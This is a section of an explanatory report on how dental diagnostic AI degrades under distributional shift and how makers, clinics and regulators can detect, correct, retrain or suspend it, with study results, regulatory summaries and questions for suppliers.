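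The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what has to happen before recalibration. For a dental clinic, Swaminathan and colleagues have the better argument in most cases, because a blind rereading of old and new X-rays takes days and can prevent a bad correction that lasts for years. If patients are at risk before the rereading is finished, the clinic can stop relying on the affected outputs without changing the model.

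Those who know the cause can also tell when recalibration will fall short. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* attributes the disappointing results of some updated models to large differences between populations in how risk factors were linked to deaths. Adjusting the overall level of risk can't correct for those differences.

### Automatic correction for a new scanner

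Correcting a model doesn't always require labels when a change in equipment causes the errors. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) matches a model's outputs on images from a new mammography machine to its outputs on images from a reference machine by rank. Suppose an output of 0.70 is higher than 90% of the recent outputs for the new machine. If the output at the same rank for the reference machine was 0.40, the method replaces 0.70 with 0.40. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change.

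Researchers trained a model, set its threshold on images from one manufacturer's machines, and tested it on about 4,000 examinations from each of three other manufacturers. They measured Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| Machine | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

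The index more than doubled on the Hungarian machines. It hardly changed on the other two, but the correction restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity there. About 250 examinations from a new machine were enough to make the correction. In a simulated software update that made images sharper, the method soon restored the balance using the previous two weeks' outputs.

The method assumes that the AUC and prevalence are about the same on both machines. In the *Peer Review File*, the third reviewer asked how an automated version would avoid correcting the wrong kind of shift. The reviewer also doubted that matching outputs could make up for poorer images, and pointed out that Hungarian and British women might differ in ways unrelated to the machines.

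Roschewitz and colleagues replied that the AUC had held up on all the machines, and that the method had restored the balance despite any differences between the populations. To address the main objection, they proposed monitoring patient characteristics and waiting a few days before correcting a detected shift, so that a person could look for other causes. In the published paper, they advise against automatic correction when too little is known about the cause. The reviewer then agreed that they had clarified most of the issues. But a process that waits for human inspection is no longer fully automatic, and patient characteristics may not reveal a change in disease.

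The same drop in flags can call for opposite corrections, depending on the cause. In the dental example, suppose the share of patients flagged falls from 40% to 17.5% because caries has become rarer. Matching the outputs to the reference would bring the share back to 40%, so the software would flag 400 of every 1,000 patients when only 100 have caries, and at least three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. If a new sensor caused the fall instead, raising the outputs could be right, and a prevalence correction would lower them further.

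If prevalence and equipment have both changed, the maker can first draw a reference set with the new prevalence and then match the outputs. This requires a reliable estimate of prevalence, preferably from diagnosed patients, because the new equipment may distort an estimate based on the model's outputs.

### Retraining with local data

Retraining changes the model's formula, so it can improve the ranking of patients. The best dental evidence is still Krois and colleagues' study, in which sensitivity in Lucknow rose most steeply with the first hundred or so local images. A maker may therefore not need thousands of local images to find out whether retraining is worthwhile.

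A model retrained only on recent patients can lose what it learned from earlier ones. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, tested a way to prevent this using records from 141,696 patients at a Kansas hospital. The share of patients who developed acute kidney injury fell from 16.9% in 2010 to 12.8% in 2017. The team trained a model on the first two years of data and tested it on each of the next six.

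Refitting the model on the newer data improved the AUC in nearly all comparisons. The gain tended to grow as the original model aged, but never exceeded 0.051. The team then adapted the old model to the new data, trained a second model on the new data alone, and used a third formula to set the weight of each. This combination did better than refitting alone. All the patients came from one hospital and the data were records instead of images, so the size of the gain may not carry over to dental X-rays.

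These tests measured performance on new patients, so they don't show how much accuracy the updated models lost on earlier ones. In Krois and colleagues' study, replacing all the Berlin training images with Lucknow ones lowered F1 in Berlin by about 3 points. Before releasing a retrained dental model, the maker should test it on a fixed set of earlier patients as well as on new local ones. Otherwise, a model retrained for nursing home residents could get worse at reading children's dental images, and tests on residents alone wouldn't detect the decline.

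Foundation models might reduce the local data needed for retraining. Developers train them on large collections of images, mostly without diagnoses, and then adapt them to particular tasks. Dental versions appeared in 2025 and 2026, but no published study seems to show that they need less correction when disease patterns change. They still need to be corrected for prevalence, because a patient's X-ray doesn't show how common caries is among the clinic's other patients.

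### Training across dental centres

A single practice rarely has enough images to retrain a model, and privacy rules can prevent practices from pooling them. *Federated Learning in Dentistry* points out that people can sometimes identify a patient from an anonymized dental X-ray, because teeth and fillings are so individual. Federated learning lets centres train a shared model without sharing their images. Each centre trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends the updated weights to a central server, which combines them, usually by averaging, and sends the result back for another round.

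*From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation* found only two dental studies of federated training that met its criteria, and both concerned outlining teeth, not detecting disease. One, by Schneider and colleagues, used 4,177 panoramic X-rays from nine centres. *Federated Learning-Based CNN Models for Orthodontic Skeletal Classification and Diagnosis* reports that at eight of the nine centres, federated training gave better results on the centre's own images than local training did. The Charité in Berlin, which had the most images, gained little on its own images. On images from all the centres combined, the federated models did better than every locally trained model, including the Charité's.

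*Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular* (2026) compared the options for a different task, detecting whether a wisdom tooth overlaps the nerve canal in the lower jaw. Training on pooled images gave the best results across sites, and federated training came second. Models trained at one site did well there but poorly elsewhere. The study recommends pooling where the law allows, and otherwise calibrating the federated model and reporting its results for each site.

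Joint training will probably help less with caries than with outlining teeth, because dentists largely agree on where a tooth ends but often disagree about early lesions. Averaging the models won't show which centre's labels are right. Prevalence also differs between centres, so each one may still need its own correction afterwards.

### Learning from the model's own influence

Retraining can preserve a model's errors if the new labels come from dentists who saw its flags. The table shows where the wrong labels occur in the earlier example of a dentist who worked with the flags on screen.

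| What the model did | Patients | Wrong labels in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a patient with caries | 85 | 5 (6%) |
| Missed a patient with caries | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| Flagged a healthy patient | 90 | 18 (20%) |

The records are least reliable for the patients the model got wrong, whose cases matter most for retraining. In the retraining data, 40% of the cases the model missed would be labelled healthy, and a fifth of its false alarms would be labelled as caries. If the maker also tests the retrained model on these records, it will look better than it is. Collecting more records of the same kind won't help, because the errors aren't random.

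Retraining should use diagnoses that dentists recorded before they saw the model's output, or blinded readings that include patients the model didn't flag. If the budget allows only a few hundred readings, X-rays on which the model and the dentist disagreed are good candidates for training, but the test set should still be a random sample.

Retraining a model that predicts future caries poses a further problem, because treatment prompted by a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose 60% of a group of children would develop caries without extra fluoride, and 30% with it. A model retrained on the treated children would predict a 30% risk for later children with the same inputs. If the clinic gives extra fluoride only when the predicted risk is above 50%, these later children would get none, and 60% of them would develop caries. To avoid this, the maker has to know which children received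 extra fluoride, or train on children seen before the clinic began using the predictions.

### Suspending the model

A clinic can suspend software without waiting for the maker or finding the cause. It should do so when the software suddenly starts missing much more disease, or when a correction leaves sensitivity below the minimum the clinic set in advance.

Dentists who have come to rely on the software may miss more caries when it is suspended. In one of the tests described earlier, interns and specialists found 82% of caries on their own and 99% with the software's help. A clinic can reduce this risk by switching off only the part that has failed, such as caries detection on images from one sensor. It should also tell its dentists what it has switched off.

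The clinic also has to deal with patients whose X-rays the software has already misread. Suppose a sensor update lowered sensitivity from 85% to 50%, and 1,000 patients had X-rays before anyone noticed. At 10% prevalence and 90% specificity, the software would have left 860 of them unflagged, including about 50 with caries. Dentists can reread those 860 patients' X-rays, starting with patients who aren't due back soon.

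During the suspension, the software can keep running with its output hidden from the dentists. Because the output can't influence their diagnoses, the clinic and the maker can use those diagnoses to test a correction before showing them its output again. If no threshold gives a useful net benefit and the maker can't retrain the model, the clinic should withdraw it for good.

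## Decide who must watch for shift: makers, clinics and regulators

In the United States, the European Union and Great Britain, the maker of a dental AI product carries most of the legal responsibility for it after selling it. But makers rarely have confirmed diagnoses for a clinic's patients. The clinic can get them, but it sees too few patients to notice most changes. The rules below are current as of December 2026.

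| | Maker | Dental practice | Is drift named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Must report serious incidents and seek clearance for major changes | No duty to monitor under FDA rules | Only in a 2025 request for comments |
| European Union | Must monitor the device while it is on the market | Must monitor it from August 2028 | No |
| Great Britain | Must monitor the device, under stricter rules since June 2025 | Should monitor it and help the maker, according to official guidance | Yes, in guidance |

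### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears dental AI based on tests done before sale. Afterwards, federal rules (21 CFR Part 803) require makers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The rules exempt dentists' offices, which can report voluntarily. A slow loss of sensitivity may never be reported, because nobody knows about the missed lesions.

A maker that wants to correct its model also has to work out whether the change needs new clearance. The FDA's 2025 clearance letter for Smile Dx, which detects caries and periapical lesions, refers the maker to guidance on this question. A maker can make changes without applying again if they are covered by a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorized. The plan describes the expected changes, how the maker will test them and what could go wrong. Knobbe Martens' *How to Measure Performance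 for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* mentions FDA guidance on such plans for AI. A dental maker could use a plan to set a new threshold for each new sensor, but having one doesn't oblige it to look for shift.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in use and detect changes over time (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Its questions covered performance metrics, data sources and review by human experts (Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). The FDA named data drift as a possible cause of worse performance. The request was for early feedback, so it created no new duties.

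### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to dental AI. Makers must keep gathering evidence on how a device performs after sale and correct the problems they find. The regulation has no separate rule for drift.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI-enabled medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new dates in the European Parliament's summary are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Dental diagnostic software is a medical device, so the later date applies.

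From then on, Article 26 will require users of high-risk systems, including dental practices, to monitor them according to the maker's instructions. Users must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is shorter than the wait for many follow-up X-rays. The Act's closest provision to a rule on distributional shift is Article 10, which will require makers to use data that suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

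The duties could still change. The European Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Taylor Wessing describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

### Great Britain

New rules on postmarket surveillance (monitoring a device after sale) took effect in June 2025, according to Hill Dickinson's *What is next for medical devices?* (2025). Makers have stricter duties to report incidents and correct problems. AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* states that when a safety concern leads to an update, makers must investigate the root cause and tell users about the change.

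The same official advice service's page *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* also advises organizations that use the technology to "continuously monitor the technology to detect model drift" and to help the maker with surveillance. Legal responsibility stays with the maker. A practice can report concerns through the Yellow Card scheme to the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator.

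The MHRA's *AI Airlock PMS Simulation Report*, however, uses "model drift" to mean a change in the device's algorithm. If a supplier promises to monitor model drift, the practice should therefore ask whether the monitoring covers changes in the practice's patients.

### What FDA summaries disclose

The FDA's summaries give more information about test patients than about training patients. *Denti.AI Detect*, a digest of one summary by the consultancy Innolitics, lists the product's development data as "not specified", so a buyer can't learn from it when the maker collected the training X-rays or how common disease was in them. For the test of the software alone, the digest lists 709 images from six US sites and patients aged 22 to 92. The age range doesn't show how many patients were older, because it would be the same if only one were over 60.

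The digest for another product, Videa Caries Assist, is more useful. Innolitics describes a test with dentists on 226 X-rays from ten US sites and names the sensors, so a practice can check whether its own is among them. It reports that 49% of patients were aged 22 to 40, 38% were 41 to 60, 11% were 61 to 75 and 6% were over 76. These figures add up to 104%, so at least one must be wrong. Still, only about one patient in six was over 60, the age group in which dental status has changed most. That would be around 40 X-rays, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. The test of the software alone was larger, with 1,034 X-rays, but it too included only adults.

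Practices could calculate what to expect if makers reported a few more numbers. *AI-Augmented Digital Diagnostics in Minimally Invasive Dentistry*, a case report, gives one maker's unpublished test results. Caries was present in 604 of 6,245 image regions, or 9.7%. Sensitivity was 78.5%, specificity 94.4% and PPV 60%. From these figures, a practice where only 5% of such regions are carious could expect a PPV of about 42%. However, the maker had no separate results for periapical X-rays of the surfaces between teeth.

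Standards could make these disclosures easier to compare. The American Dental Association's Standard 1110-1, published in 2025, covers how to collect and annotate images for validation datasets. A maker that follows it may have a better test set, but a practice still needs to know how the patients in that set differ from its own.

### Will the dentist catch the errors?

A dentist makes the final diagnosis, and this is the common reply to concerns about shift. The FDA cleared Denti.AI Detect on this basis, as an aid for dental professionals reading X-rays. Experiments suggest that dentists catch some of the software's errors but adopt others.

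In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people read 25 bitewings twice, at least four weeks apart, with help from a commercial AI product only the second time. *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies* (Pul, Tichy and colleagues, 2025) tested the same product on panoramic X-rays. Thirty dentists read randomly chosen images with or without it, and 3D scans provided the reference standard. *The ADEPT study* (Devlin, Williams and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 23 dentists to look for enamel caries with or without a different product.

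| Readers | Disease found, without and with AI | Healthy cases wrongly flagged, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues: students | 59%, 60% | 5%, 3% |
| General dentists | 72%, 64% | 8%, 3% |
| Dental radiologists | 78%, 70% | 9%, 6% |
| Pul and colleagues: up to 10 years' experience | 44%, 49% | 4.4%, 1.9% |
| Over 15 years' experience | 51%, 41% | 3.8%, 2.5% |
| Devlin and colleagues: all dentists | 44%, 76% | 3.7%, 14.6% |

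In the first study, the software alone found 55% of the lesions and wrongly flagged 1% of healthy surfaces. General dentists found about 12 fewer of the 152 lesions with the software than without it. Adding its findings to their own could not have lowered their total, so they must have rejected or overlooked some lesions that they had found on their own. They also made about 11 fewer false alarms, which may be why their overall accuracy in staging lesions didn't change significantly. However, with six readers in each group, the study could easily have missed a real change. Readers were more confident with AI, even when they were wrong.

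In Pul and colleagues' trial, overall sensitivity stayed at 46%, but it rose among junior dentists and fell among senior dentists. The trial included only seven senior dentists, so the size of their decline is uncertain. One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the software.

In the study by Devlin and colleagues, dentists found much more caries with AI but also made four times as many false alarms. If 10% of surfaces had caries, the PPV of the dentists' diagnoses would fall from 57% without AI to 37% with it. Three of the four researchers had positions at the product's maker. In both caries studies, the dentists' results became more like the software's, so if shift makes a model miss more disease, its users may miss more too.

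AI can also help without this trade-off. Innolitics reports that in a test of Overjet Caries Assist with 28 dentists, sensitivity on bitewings rose from 64.6% to 78.5%, with only a small loss of specificity.

Fewer dental studies look specifically at wrong AI suggestions. Glick, Clayton and colleagues (2022) showed 41 dental students five teeth and asked whether bone was missing between the roots (*Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making*). The AI was wrong about one tooth, and students who saw its answer were significantly more likely to make the same mistake.

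*AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a larger trial with 60 faculty members and 62 students. Accuracy was 87.8% without AI and about 84% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who saw marks on the image agreed more with wrong AI answers on some difficult cases. One of these cases was tooth 18, the same tooth number as in Glick's study, so some of this evidence may come from a single X-ray. The 2026 review *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation* found no study of whether dentists accept wrong AI suggestions about periapical lesions on 3D scans.

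The evidence from mammography is stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%. A model that drifts after years of reliable use could create a similar situation, though its errors would probably be less frequent at first.

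Disease that an AI misses seems especially hard for clinicians to catch. Radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly left cancers unmarked, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed they examined those images less closely. They coped better with false flags (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). This is a concern for dentistry because the dental models tested in new places mostly missed more disease rather than raising more false alarms.

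Trust can also grow with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The reason is unclear, as it is for the NHS trainees whose agreement with AI rose over three months.

Hiding the AI's answer can protect the dentist's judgement. Dascalu, Ramezanzade and colleagues (2024), in *AI-initiated second opinions*, propose that the software prompt the dentist to get a second human opinion whenever its prediction differs from the dentist's diagnosis, without showing that prediction. This also gives the practice a diagnosis that the AI hasn't influenced, which is needed for monitoring. This approach doesn't help when the dentist and the AI miss the same lesion.

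### Why practices need to pool their results

Suppose a practice X-rays 100 patients a month, of whom 10 have caries, and the software's sensitivity falls from 85% to 70%. The practice needs about 53 patients with confirmed caries to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, even if it treats the original 85% as exact. Finding them takes more than five months, and dentists have to read about 530 patients' X-rays without seeing the software's flags. Twenty similar practices could together find 53 such patients in about eight days by X-raying about 27 patients each.

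However, pooling can hide a local failure. If a new sensor lowers sensitivity from 85% to 50% at one of the 20 practices, the average falls only to 83%. Results therefore also have to be broken down by sensor, software version and age group.

| Who monitors | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Can compare outputs across many customers and correct the model | Rarely has confirmed diagnoses, and is judging its own product |
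| Pooled registry | Can compare products and practices independently | Needs shared definitions and unbiased diagnoses |
| Professional body | Can set definitions and testing standards | Needs practices or makers to supply the data |

The most practical arrangement is probably to share the work. The maker can check each practice's flag rate for each sensor every month, because this requires no diagnoses. Groups of practices can diagnose a random sample of patients, including unflagged ones, and a professional body can publish the combined results. The American College of Radiology already runs a similar registry for medical imaging AI.

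### Questions for a supplier

A practice should ask for written answers to these questions before it signs a contract. If the supplier can't answer the first four, the practice can't tell how its patients differ from those whose data the maker used.

1. When and where did you collect the training X-rays, and how old were the patients?
2. What share of the training teeth or patients had each disease? If you added diseased cases, did you adjust the probabilities afterwards, and to what prevalence?
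3. Did your caries labels include lesions confined to the enamel? Who made the labels, and which definition of periodontitis did they use?
4. What are the sensitivity and specificity for early and advanced lesions, for children and older adults, and for teeth with fillings? How many cases is each figure based on?
5. Have you tested this version with our sensor and imaging software?
6. Will you tell us before you update the model or change its threshold, and can we go back to the old version? In the United States, which changes does your predetermined change control plan allow?
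7. Do you track our flag rate separately for each sensor? How large a change triggers an investigation, and how soon would you tell us?
8. How do you find out about disease that the software missed?
9. Can we export every output, with its probability and software version, and keep it for at least two years?
10. Can we hide the flags until the dentist has recorded a diagnosis?
11. If the software fails on one sensor, can you switch it off for that sensor alone and give us a list of the patients whose X-rays need another reading?
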